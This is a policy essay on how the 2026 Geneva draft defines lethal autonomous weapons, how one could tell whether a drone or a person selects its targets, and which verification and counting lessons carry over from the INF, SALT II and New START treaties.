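The adopted words, "in a way that results in loss of life", are closer to what Russia wanted. By themselves, they would make a weapon's classification depend on whether an attack killed anyone, which nobody can know beforehand. The chair had pointed this out when he rejected similar wording. The capability test removes this problem because a weapon has to be able to kill but doesn't have to kill every time. Panama's civilian would therefore not change the weapon's classification.

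It also means that the lethality condition excludes very few weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that many systems built only to attack equipment can cause deaths, for example when debris falls on an inhabited area. A drone that catches other drones in a net could kill someone if it dropped one over a street. If deaths of this kind count, almost every weapon that can attack by itself is lethal. If they don't, the drafters will have to specify whose death counts and how directly the weapon must cause it, because the opening sentence specifies neither.

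### Targets that people have already chosen

Most guided missiles steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen, and few governments want to call them LAWS. The second sentence of sub-paragraph A is meant to exclude them. Under that sentence, a system falls outside the characterisation when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" themselves. The chair added the sentence on 5 March 2026, and it reached roughly its later form in June, as Sari recounts.

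Ireland, Brazil, Pakistan and New Zealand were uneasy about this sentence. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Ireland said that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable as the system operates for longer and over a wider area. Suppose an officer sees three military lorries in a car park and launches a munition that waits nearby for six hours before it attacks. A person chose the target, but by then the lorries may have left, or civilians may have parked beside them. Under the exclusion, the munition might not count as a LAWS.

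Brazil proposed adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. In den Bosch first tried the wording "and the moment of engagement", which would require people to determine the moment as well as the target. He was thinking of systems that lie dormant for a long time after someone has set their targets. Britain objected that nobody determines the exact moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided munition meets its target. Singapore said the same of missiles and torpedoes, whose targets move. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and Ireland thought this might work.

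"Circumstances" is the better word, because an old judgement becomes unreliable when the situation at the target changes, which can happen in two minutes on a busy road or not at all in two days at sea. But the word is also vague. The understandings that In den Bosch read out on the last day mention neither the moment nor the circumstances of an attack, so they do not indicate when a human choice becomes too old to count.

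Delegates also argued over where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every target in the group. Mexico wanted to delete "group of" for much the same reason. In den Bosch kept "specific group of targets" because he thought Bangladesh's wording would make the reference to a group superfluous. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on the last day that the phrase means a grouping that people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if people choose only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

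His distinction partly answers the earlier question about a brigade that sends drones against a tank formation whose tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The brigade chose a formation, which suggests the drones fall outside the characterisation. But if the drones can no longer tell those tanks from others and attack any tank in the area, their target is a category, so they could come under the characterisation partway through the flight.

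This exposes a larger problem with paragraph 25. Its opening sentence classifies a weapon by what it can do, but the exclusion classifies it by what people did in a particular attack. An American statement to the Geneva talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), shows how much the results can differ, using the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The American military calls the missile semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank he has identified, but autonomous if he sends it to circle over an area and find tanks by itself, although its technical characteristics are the same in both cases.

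Paragraph 25 can be read in two ways for this missile. On a capability reading, the missile is always a LAWS because it can always search for tanks. That fits the chair's understandings but makes the exclusion almost redundant, since a weapon that can only pursue a target chosen for it cannot select targets and so falls outside the opening sentence anyway. On a use reading, the exclusion applies to any attack in which a person chose the tank. That gives the exclusion a purpose but weakens the rule that capability decides. Czechia favoured something like the use reading, and asked the group to consider what people and machines each do in a particular operational context as well as how a system is built. The two readings give different results only for weapons with a choice of modes.

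### Six weapons

Paragraph 25 determines which weapons the rest of the report applies to, but does not ban any of them. The prohibition on targeting people that the ICRC (2026) recommends would be a separate rule. France reminded delegates that humanitarian law still governs any weapon outside the definition.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, is a LAWS under this text because it is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" targets. It entered service in 1980, and the United States and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Under sub-paragraph A, it does not matter that the crew decides what kinds of object it may shoot at. The gun is also not excluded on the ground that incoming missiles have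 no crew, because it can shoot down crewed aircraft too. Czechia had asked the group not to cover missile defences and similar systems automatically, but the chair's understandings do not allow an exception based on defensive purpose. The owners' best option is to seek an exemption under sub-paragraph C.

An ordinary anti-vehicle mine, which explodes when something heavy presses on it, probably falls outside the definition, but this depends on what "selecting" means. Sari argues that a mine applies no discriminating criteria and does not choose between alternatives, and reports that states in the group widely regard mines as outside the definition. A protocol to the Convention already regulates them. Lundgren and Wood, however, count landmines as autonomous under the standard definition, which the Geneva text resembles. The exclusion for chosen targets does not apply, because the soldier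 who buries a mine does not know which vehicle will drive over it. The case for leaving mines out is weaker for a mine that compares a vehicle's sound or magnetic field with a stored profile and ignores everything that does not match. Such a mine applies criteria, much as the Phalanx does, so paragraph 25 seems to cover it.

A fire-and-forget anti-tank missile such as the American Javelin is the clearest case for exclusion. The gunner locks the missile's seeker onto a tank before firing, and the missile then guides itself. The gunner has determined the specific target, and the missile cannot search for another kind of target or choose among several tanks. Sari considers missiles that lock on after launch to be outside the definition too, when the operator fires at a predetermined target and expects the missile to find it. If the operator widens the search so that the missile may attack any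 tank in an area, the case is the same as the American example, and the missile's status depends on which reading of the exclusion prevails.

The radar-hunting Harpy is a LAWS. It flies to an area, listens for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval. Its operators have chosen only a category of target, which the chair expressly distinguished from a specific group. The definition covers the Harpy even though it attacks equipment, because radars have crews and sub-paragraph B covers attacks that damage only objects. The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals, but Sari places it outside the definition because the crew fires it at a radar they have already identified. A crew might also launch a Harpy against one known radar, and on the use reading it would fall outside the definition for that flight. But if another hostile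 radar switched on first, the Harpy could attack that one instead, so the crew would have chosen a target without being sure that the Harpy would attack it.

A small drone whose pilot chooses a vehicle before the software locks on for the last stretch usually falls outside the definition, again because of the exclusion for a specific target. Ireland's objection has little force here, since typically only seconds pass between choice and impact. The case is harder if the vehicle passes behind a house and the software loses it. A simple tracker, which follows a patch of the image, will probably miss. A tracker that uses a trained model to recognise vehicles may find one on the other side of the house, possibly a different one. Software that can switch to a new vehicle has some ability, though limited, to identify and select targets, so the drone arguably meets the definition's opening sentence.

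The last case is a remotely piloted drone with an autonomous mode that its pilots are ordered not to use. The pilots choose every target, and the drone has never attacked anything by itself. On the capability reading it is a LAWS, because its software could select and engage a target if someone switched the mode on. On the use reading it has been outside the characterisation on every flight so far. The capability reading is stronger here. When the drone is in storage, no one has determined a target for it, so the exclusion does not apply, and the drone still meets the opening sentence.

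### What an inspector would have to establish

A state could therefore own a large fleet of LAWS and truthfully say that people have made every decision to fire. An inspector could not determine whether the weapons are LAWS from flight records, pilots' orders or training manuals, because these documents only cover how the weapons are used. A demonstration would not help much either, because a drone that waits for its pilot during the demonstration might still be able to operate without one.

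To show that a drone falls outside paragraph 25, its owner would have to prove that it cannot attack autonomously. This is much harder than proving that it can, which takes only one successful autonomous attack on a test range. It would be easier for the owner to declare every doubtful drone a LAWS. That would be honest, but if many states did so, the category would include so many human-piloted weapons that its size would be a poor measure of how many machines choose their own targets.

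Like Lundgren and Wood's base definition, the text sets no limit on how much someone may change a drone before judging what it is capable of. Most people would call a drone capable if its autonomous mode were one tap away in a menu. But the mode might be locked behind a password that only the manufacturer knows, or stored on a memory card in another building. In the memory card case, the drone is not capable now but could be within minutes. Drafters could count only the software installed at the time of inspection, which would be easier to check but very easy to evade. Counting any software that the owner has available and can load within, say, a day would close that loophole, but inspectors would then need access to software archives as well as weapons.

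The characterisation does not use AI as a criterion, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a weapon's software is AI. Nigeria and Bulgaria praised it for being neutral about technology. The Phalanx and the Harpy meet it without needing a trained model. A piloted drone does not meet it if its AI only draws attention to objects, a supporting role that UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes. A treaty limited to AI-controlled weapons would need an additional clause, and its inspectors would have to find out both whether a drone can choose its targets and how it does so.

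## Why observers cannot see what controls a weapon

Rival intelligence services, United Nations investigators and journalists usually have to judge a weapon from the outside, without its owner's help. The argument that they cannot tell what controls it has four premises:

1. Software determines whether a person or the machine selects the target.
2. That software has no reliable outward sign.
3. The same hardware can operate with a pilot choosing targets or with software choosing them.
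4. The owner can switch quickly from one mode to the other.

If all four are true, someone watching a drone on the ground, or even during an attack, can't tell which kind it is. A correct judgement may also be out of date by the next day.

Software determines whether a person or AI controls most advanced drones, but hardware determines this for some weapons. A cheap drone with a camera and a radio but no processor able to analyse images cannot pick a vehicle out of a landscape, so a person has to. A drone with no receiver cannot take orders after launch, although someone may have given it a target beforehand. The difficult cases are drones with a camera, a radio and a processor that can analyse images. Even with a complete copy of the software, an inspector could learn only that a drone has both a manual and an autonomous mode, not which one the operator used on a particular day.

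There is good evidence that the same hardware can be used under autonomous or manual control. The Kargu-2, a small four-rotor Turkish attack drone, has both modes, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). The Russian V2U, which reportedly finds its own targets, also has a manual mode in which an operator flies it using its camera over a mobile phone network, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

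The speed of switching depends on what the owner has prepared. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that updating software is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant, but this assumes that the state already has working software. A state without it would have to collect images, train a model and test it in the air, and any drones without a suitable processor would need one.

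Most of the argument depends on the claim that the software has no reliable outward sign. Mittelsteadt argues that AI runs without visible markers and that no standard set of components reveals it. Lamberth and Scharre add that observers may be able to see an autonomous vehicle's sensors but not its algorithm. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not prove that no sign exists. Arms inspectors have previously found a way to distinguish weapons that looked alike.

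### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This included the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. Both were mobile missiles that travelled in sealed canisters, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

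Accounts differ on how similar the missiles were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls them externally identical. Help Net Security's summary of that article, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, mentions only an identical first stage. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the SS-25 as slightly larger.

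The most detailed account is an official American history of the inspections in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. According to this history, the missiles' first stages, canisters and railcars were physically similar, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long. This fits the treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987), which allowed a new missile to have one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided that no other stage was similar. "Externally identical" therefore reasonably describes the closed canisters but not the missiles.

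The parties used different methods at the factory and in the field. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk plant, which assembled the SS-25 and had previously assembled the SS-20. They could not enter the plant, but they could weigh, measure and scan the railcars that left it and, eight times a year, have a canister opened. During a dispute over scanning in March 1990, the inspectors asked the Soviets to open one. An American who was there recalled in The Moscow Times (2015) that they shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25.

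At missile bases, inspectors measured neutrons. The plutonium in a warhead emits them constantly, and many pass through the wall of a canister. An SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so the two gave different readings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. These became the benchmark.
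2. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from the outside and compared the result with the benchmark.
3. If the two differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

An SS-20 carrying only one of its three warheads might have passed the neutron test, and the random opening gave inspectors some chance of catching it. But without the other two warheads, the missile would have lost most of what made it worth hiding. The test worked well because it detected the warheads, which gave the missile its military value. The equipment was useful enough that later treaties adopted it. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors then used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

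A stored warhead emits neutrons, but a switched-off drone gives no sign of which program is in its memory. When the drone is running, its processor draws power, heats up and gives off faint radio waves, and a sensor close enough might record these effects. But the drone's trained model does almost the same work under human control as under AI control. Inspectors would need a reference recording for each mode, and any software update could make the recordings useless. The owner could also disguise the signal by adding meaningless calculations, with little effect on the drone's performance.

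Fujimoto and Benz argue more generally that past verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. They are mainly concerned with predicting whether a system will do harm, which is harder than finding out whether the system or a person chooses the target, but the lack of such measurements affects both problems.

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the term "distinguishability" for how easily outsiders can tell a weapon from something permitted. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives their examples of missile silos, which are large and fixed, and industrial fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A drone that can switch between manual and AI control is more like the fermenter. In one respect it is even harder to classify, because making a biological agent may leave traces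 in a fermenter, but a drone can return to manual mode without leaving any trace an outsider could see.

### Outward signs and how they mislead

Observers cannot establish whether a person is controlling a weapon by checking for a radio signal. Wire-guided missiles and the fibre-optic drones now common in Ukraine give off no control signal, although a person steers them all the way. A drone that does transmit may be sending video to people who only watch. A short transmission to the drone just before it dives would suggest an order, but it could also be a routine exchange between two computers. The V2U's signals are also hard to isolate. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, its modem uses a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so its traffic would mix with that of ordinary phones.

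Reaction time may indicate whether software is steering a drone, but not whether software chose the target. People need roughly a quarter of a second to respond to something they see, so a drone that corrects its course much faster is probably steering itself. But a drone that follows a lorry its pilot selected will react just as quickly as one that selected the lorry itself. A long pause doesn't show that a person made the decision either, because a programmer can make software wait. Observers also rarely know when the drone first detected its target, so they can't measure how long the decision took.

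A drone that keeps attacking while the defenders jam its radio is stronger evidence of autonomy. If the jamming works, nobody is steering the drone by radio. But the pilot may have locked it onto a target before losing contact, or someone may have programmed the coordinates of a building before launch. The defenders may also be jamming the wrong frequency. To rule these out, an observer would have to see the drone lose its link and then turn toward a vehicle that arrived afterwards, because nobody could have chosen that vehicle earlier. This would be good evidence that the drone selected its own target, but it would require a continuous recording of the drone, the radio signals and the target area, which people under attack seldom have.

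Coordinated movement can mislead observers about what controls a group of drones. At a light show, hundreds of drones move together without making any choices, because a designer has plotted every path in advance. STM, which makes the Kargu drone, reported a 2026 exercise in which 20 Kargus took off under one operator, detected and classified targets autonomously, shared them with one another and attacked together. STM also says that the Kargu detects and engages targets entirely under operator control. The two statements are compatible if the operator approved the targets before the attack. A spectator would see 20 drones dive at the same time with or without that approval.

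An observer could learn more from several signs together than from any one alone. Fast corrections under effective jamming, for example, would at least show that software was steering, but not whether it had chosen the target. Last-stage guidance, which both sides in Ukraine use, produces the same combination after a pilot has chosen the target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known attempt to establish from outside whether a weapon attacked autonomously concerns Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that forces of the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. It said that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted the troops down and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data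 connectivity" with an operator.

The panel's wording does not establish that a robot killed people on its own initiative, though many news outlets reported it as the first such case. "Without requiring" describes what a weapon can do when it has no link, and leaves open whether it had one. The "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit which convoys. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, noted in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone without human supervision.

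The sentence about connectivity may not be specific to the Kargu-2. It refers to autonomous weapons in the plural, and the panel's list of arms transfers also includes a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone that attacks without human approval. The panel credited autonomous weapons and larger drones with defeating Haftar's air defence systems, which use radar. It did not connect the Harpy to those attacks, so this reading is only a possibility, but readers who assumed that every statement about autonomous weapons described the Kargu-2 went beyond the text.

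The evidence was thin. The panel's account of this phase of the war cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses, its own analysis and social media commentary. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the fighting and the pandemic had forced the panel to gather most of its information remotely. It argues that, without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could claim that they had flown fully autonomously. Intercepted signals would have had the limits already described, but they would have been much better evidence than witness accounts, since a soldier running from a drone cannot know whether a person is flying it.

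The panel also did not need to settle the question. Its job was to identify violations of the embargo, and supplying a Kargu-2 was a violation whichever mode the weapon was used in. To establish the violation, the panel had to identify the weapon and its supplier, which investigators can often do from photographs.

The Turkish side denied autonomous attacks. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports the manufacturer's denial. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the armed forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Turkish military sources confirmed to Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but said that the drones had operated autonomously only on the way to the target area, where operators took over and decided whether to strike.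 These sources were in a position to know, but they were anonymous and had an obvious interest in denying autonomous attacks.

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that it is impossible to say whether the attack crossed the threshold. It trusts a manufacturer's claims about artificial intelligence no more than a government's assurance that a human is always in the loop. It guesses that the Kargu-2 could recognise moving objects but could not set priorities or apply the law of war, and was therefore not quite a killer robot. That is a higher threshold than the 2026 Geneva characterisation, which the Kargu-2 meets if its autonomous mode works as advertised, regardless of what happened in Libya.

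In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn says that the Kargu-2 can attack people autonomously and that the only real question is whether an operator decided to use it that way. The manufacturer's later statements dispute that it has this ability. On the public evidence, the Kargu-2 was in Libya and probably had an autonomous mode, but neither that evidence nor the denials establish whether it used that mode to choose a target. The drone's own records, or recordings of its radio traffic during the attack, might have settled the matter.

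### What captured drones in Ukraine have revealed

In Ukraine, investigators have been able to examine the weapons themselves. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published what it found when it took apart a V2U, a Russian drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the service found a single satellite navigation module and a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia processor that can run trained models. The service said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously.

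Anyone with the wreckage could check which parts it contains, but the parts don't prove the statement about targets, because they also have a less alarming explanation. Militarnyi reports that the V2U presumably navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, since jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. Navigation alone would justify the processor. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the camera and processor could detect, identify and engage Ukrainian forces if the Russians have trained the models effectively. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that the Ukrainian classification lacks independent confirmation.

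Ukrainian intelligence may have better evidence than a list of parts. The V2U carries a solid-state drive, and an engineer who could read it might find a model trained to recognise vehicles and the code that connects it to the controls. That would establish fairly well that the drone can select targets itself. But the drone also has a manual mode, so it would still be uncertain whether the software or an operator chose the target on a particular flight.

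Finding out which functions a weapon's processor controls requires a much closer inspection than identifying the chip. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in Russia's new C-71 cruise missile. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports Nvidia's statement that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups. The OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in an incident database, treats the discovery as a strong sign that the missile uses AI. The missile may well use AI, but perhaps only to navigate, which would make it AI-enabled and not AI-controlled.

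A missing part can be more informative. TechRadar quotes a description of a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, that had "only a camera and a computer". If the drone really had no receiver or cable, nobody could have steered it after launch. It would have flown to a programmed place, followed a target that someone had already chosen, or found one itself. An investigator could therefore rule out a pilot, but could not conclude that software selected the target, because only the third possibility requires it.

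The clearest claim of autonomous killing in this war came from an insider, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. A June 2026 report quoted him as saying that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. He said that after someone switched them to "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially fields no such systems.

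Kokhanovskyy works in the industry and may benefit from the publicity, so his account needs corroboration. But if it is accurate, software selected and killed people on one of the most closely watched battlefields in history, and the public did not learn of it for about two years. Drones flying without a live link were already common in Ukraine, so the lack of radio signals would not have stood out. Small Wars Journal adds that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video, and the explosion destroys much of the drone.

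Last-stage guidance makes the evidence harder to interpret. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. This is hard to reconcile with the software many Ukrainian drones use to follow a vehicle after the pilot has chosen it, unless the government does not count a simple tracker as AI. A Russian engineer who recovered such a drone would find a camera, a processor and tracking code. To learn whether the drone could also choose a vehicle itself, the engineer would have to work out what the code does when no pilot has marked one.

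### Detecting a single weapon and detecting a policy

Capturing a weapon gives observers their best chance of learning what controls it. An intact drone may contain its program, its list of permitted targets, its last mode setting and a log of the flight, which would show what controlled that drone. The owner can make this information harder to recover by encrypting the storage or keeping the program in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. UNIDIR warns that even examining the inside of a weapon won't always show clearly what it can do.

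One captured drone is weak evidence of an army's policy, since it might be a prototype or a unit's own modification. A larger sample is stronger evidence. If a fraction *p* of a fleet carries target-selection software, the probability that *n* randomly captured drones all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10 percent and *n* is 29, this probability is about 5 percent. An investigator who found no such software in 29 randomly captured drones could therefore be fairly confident that less than a tenth of the fleet carried it.

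But captured drones are not a random sample. Drones that hit their targets destroy themselves, so investigators mostly see the ones that failed, and a commander can keep the most sensitive types away from places where the enemy might recover them. Finding a capability in captured drones is therefore stronger evidence than not finding it. Finding the same target-selection software in 20 drones from different units would be strong evidence that the army issues it as standard, but it would not show how often operators use it.

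Intelligence on testing and training can reveal intentions that a captured weapon cannot. Developers have to find out whether a drone attacks the right objects, so they need a range with vehicles, decoys and probably jammers. Satellites can photograph the range, but analysts would have trouble telling a test of target selection from a test of last-stage tracking, because drones fly into old lorries in both. A developer who talks, an intercepted test report or a training manual would be much more useful. If an army expects thousands of soldiers to use an autonomous mode, it has to teach them when to switch it on, and some of them will be captured or will talk. This evidence can reveal the army's policy even if it doesn't identify any drone that follows it.

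Large programmes are hard to hide, but some parts of them are easier to see than others. Daley argues that training the most advanced AI models is fairly conspicuous, since it requires thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of power, and cooling. But a drone's model for recognising tanks is small enough to train on a few ordinary computers, in a building that looks like any other office. Purchases of parts are easier to trace. Ukrainian intelligence has named Russian and Chinese suppliers of V2U parts, and a state that bought 100,000 suitable processors would probably attract attention. Those purchases would show how many drones might be able to select targets, but not whether they do, because a fleet that used AI only to navigate would need the same processors.

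The number of pilots may be a better clue. A person can fly only one attack drone at a time by hand, so an army that regularly had 5,000 in the air with 500 trained pilots must have automated something. The extra drones could be flying to fixed coordinates, but that would not explain repeated hits on moving vehicles far from any pilot. Over several months of war, observers could use figures like these to infer a policy of autonomous attack, even if nobody could prove that any particular strike was autonomous.

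Most of this evidence appears only after fighting begins. In peacetime, a state could train its pilots only in the manual mode and restrict knowledge of the autonomous one to a small team. Other governments would have no wreckage to examine or attacks to count, and the state could plausibly say the processors were for navigation. Unless someone on that team talked, they would have to rely on the state to tell them what the drones can do.

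## What states would declare, and how declared weapons would be counted

Other governments would depend heavily on a state's own account of its drones, so a treaty needs to make a false account easy to disprove. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how nuclear treaties did this. States without nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they hold and where. The lists that Washington and Moscow exchanged under New START and some earlier treaties also gave the weapons' dimensions.

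Baker argues that such reports help even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to expose. A rival has to know about many of a government's bases to disprove a national total of missiles, but a visit to one base may be enough if the government reports a number for each. A liar also has to keep many statements consistent. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The agency included this discrepancy in the report where it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

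A useful declaration of drones would list each drone or batch separately. An entry might give the type, serial numbers, base, sensors and processor, the critical functions the software can perform, and the software version installed. The list would be long and go out of date quickly, because an army at war can use up a thousand small drones in days. Earlier declarations covered far fewer items. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

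### Five units of account

The total a state declares depends on what it counts. Suppose it owns 1,000 identical drones. Two hundred of them have targeting software that can identify, select and engage vehicles, and the other 800 could receive it. Four versions of the software are in use because units update at different times. All four use the same two trained models, one for daylight and one for thermal images.

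| Unit of account | Declared total |
|---|---|
| Each weapon with the software installed | 200 |
| Each weapon that can receive the software | 1,000 |
| Each type of weapon | 1 |
| Each software version | 4 |
| Each autonomous function | 3 |
| Each trained model | 2 |

All six totals are accurate. To see which could support a limit, suppose the state copies the software onto the remaining 800 drones. It then has five times as many drones that can choose their own targets, but only the figure in the top row changes. If a programmer instead fixes a minor bug and issues a fifth version, the number of versions rises although the force is no stronger. Merging the two models into one would halve the number of models without removing any capability.

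Counting functions on each drone, rather than once for the whole fleet, would give 600. This total would reflect the copying, but it would treat a drone with three autonomous functions as equal to three drones with one each. A drone that only identifies objects for its pilot doesn't pose the kind of threat the treaty addresses, and three of them don't pose the same threat as one drone that attacks by itself.

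Weapons are therefore the best unit for a numerical limit. Types, versions, functions and models are still worth declaring because inspectors would then know what to expect on a particular drone. But the number of weapons in this example could be 200 or 1,000, depending on how much work an owner may do on a drone before others judge what it is capable of. The Geneva characterisation does not specify this. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with missiles in the 1970s.

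### Counting every missile of a tested type

By 1979, a single missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this in SALT II (the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979), which capped launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles at a combined 1,320. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

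SALT II used a counting rule in place of inspections. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if the country had also tested it with a single warhead. Every launcher of a type developed and tested for such missiles also counted against the limit. In two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the parties agreed to count all the intercontinental missile launchers, so nobody had to establish what each silo held.

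An equivalent rule for software would count all drones of a type as autonomous once one of them has found and attacked a target by itself in a test. The state in the example would declare 1,000, and nobody would have to read the memory of the other 800. The rule would also cover a drone whose autonomous mode is stored on a memory card in another building.

The rule worked for missiles because each side could watch the other's flight tests by radar. Outsiders learn much less from a drone test, since they can rarely tell whether software or a pilot chose the target. Developers can also do much of the testing in simulation or on a different airframe. Defining "type" is also difficult. The mechanism that releases and aims a missile's multiple warheads is part of that missile's design, but targeting software can move from one drone model to another with modest changes. A state could therefore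 test the software on a type it owns ten of and keep it ready for a type it owns ten thousand of.

Hardware is a better trigger for the rule. Every armed drone with a suitable camera and a processor able to run a recognition model would count, whatever anyone had tested on it. The treaty could instead apply the rule when a state declares the software on any drone of a type, or when someone captures a drone that carries it. But declaring the 200 would then make the other 800 count too, so a state that declared honestly would have five times as many drones counted as under the installed-software rule.

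### Visible differences between variants

The type rule would have been too strict for aircraft, because countries use the same airframe for different jobs. So SALT II allowed exceptions for planes with "functionally related observable differences", features that the other side could see with its own satellites and that indicated whether a plane could perform a bomber's mission. For example, the Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers that served as tankers, and it agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

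The treaty was less strict about existing heavy bombers. To show that a B-52 did not carry long-range cruise missiles, the United States needed only an externally visible difference, which did not have to be related to function. The Air Force marked the B-52Gs that did carry the missiles with strakelets, small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. The strakelets also housed larger air inlets for cooling. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982) questioned a plan to spend $35 million adding them to 96 B-52Hs. All the B-52Hs were going to carry cruise missiles, and their larger engines already made them look different. The report suggested that a special marking might be enough.

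Under SALT II, an unarmed drone did not count as a cruise missile if its external design distinguished it from one, and the parties promised not to convert either into a long-range version of the other. This rule helps separate surveillance drones from attack drones, but it does not help distinguish between attack drones that differ only in their software.

A marking unrelated to a weapon's function can be useful only if the other side has some independent reason to believe it. The marking of B-52H bombers under New START is an example where that reason was missing. Between 2015 and 2017, the United States converted 41 B-52Hs to carry only conventional weapons. Scappatura and Tanter (2024) explain in *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* that the bombers that can still carry nuclear weapons are marked by a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of the rear fuselage. The fins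 are reportedly antennas that no longer work, so removing them does not change what a bomber can carry.

The important changes were electrical. According to a 2018 Russian complaint, American technicians had removed a switch and a connecting box, blocked their mountings and capped the wires. Russian inspectors said they could not verify that this left the bomber unable to use nuclear weapons. They were allowed equipment such as measuring tapes, torches and radiation detectors, but nothing for testing how electronics worked. Scappatura and Tanter describe the parts as essentially "black boxes" and expect the same problem in future treaties. They also quote the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig, who concluded that the United States had complied with the letter of New START because the treaty did not require the conversion to be irreversible.

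The Russian inspectors at least had specific parts to look at. Deleting targeting software from a drone leaves no capped wire or empty mounting to inspect. A painted stripe on the 800 drones without the software would show only what their owner had declared.

The closest equivalent to a functional difference would be leaving out the processor. A drone whose camera sends video directly to the radio, with no computer able to analyse it, cannot recognise a lorry. An inspector who opened the drone could see the difference, but a satellite couldn't, so the difference would fail SALT II's visibility requirement. The owner could fit processors later, but would have to buy 800 of them and modify every drone, which is slower than copying a file and easier for foreign intelligence to notice.

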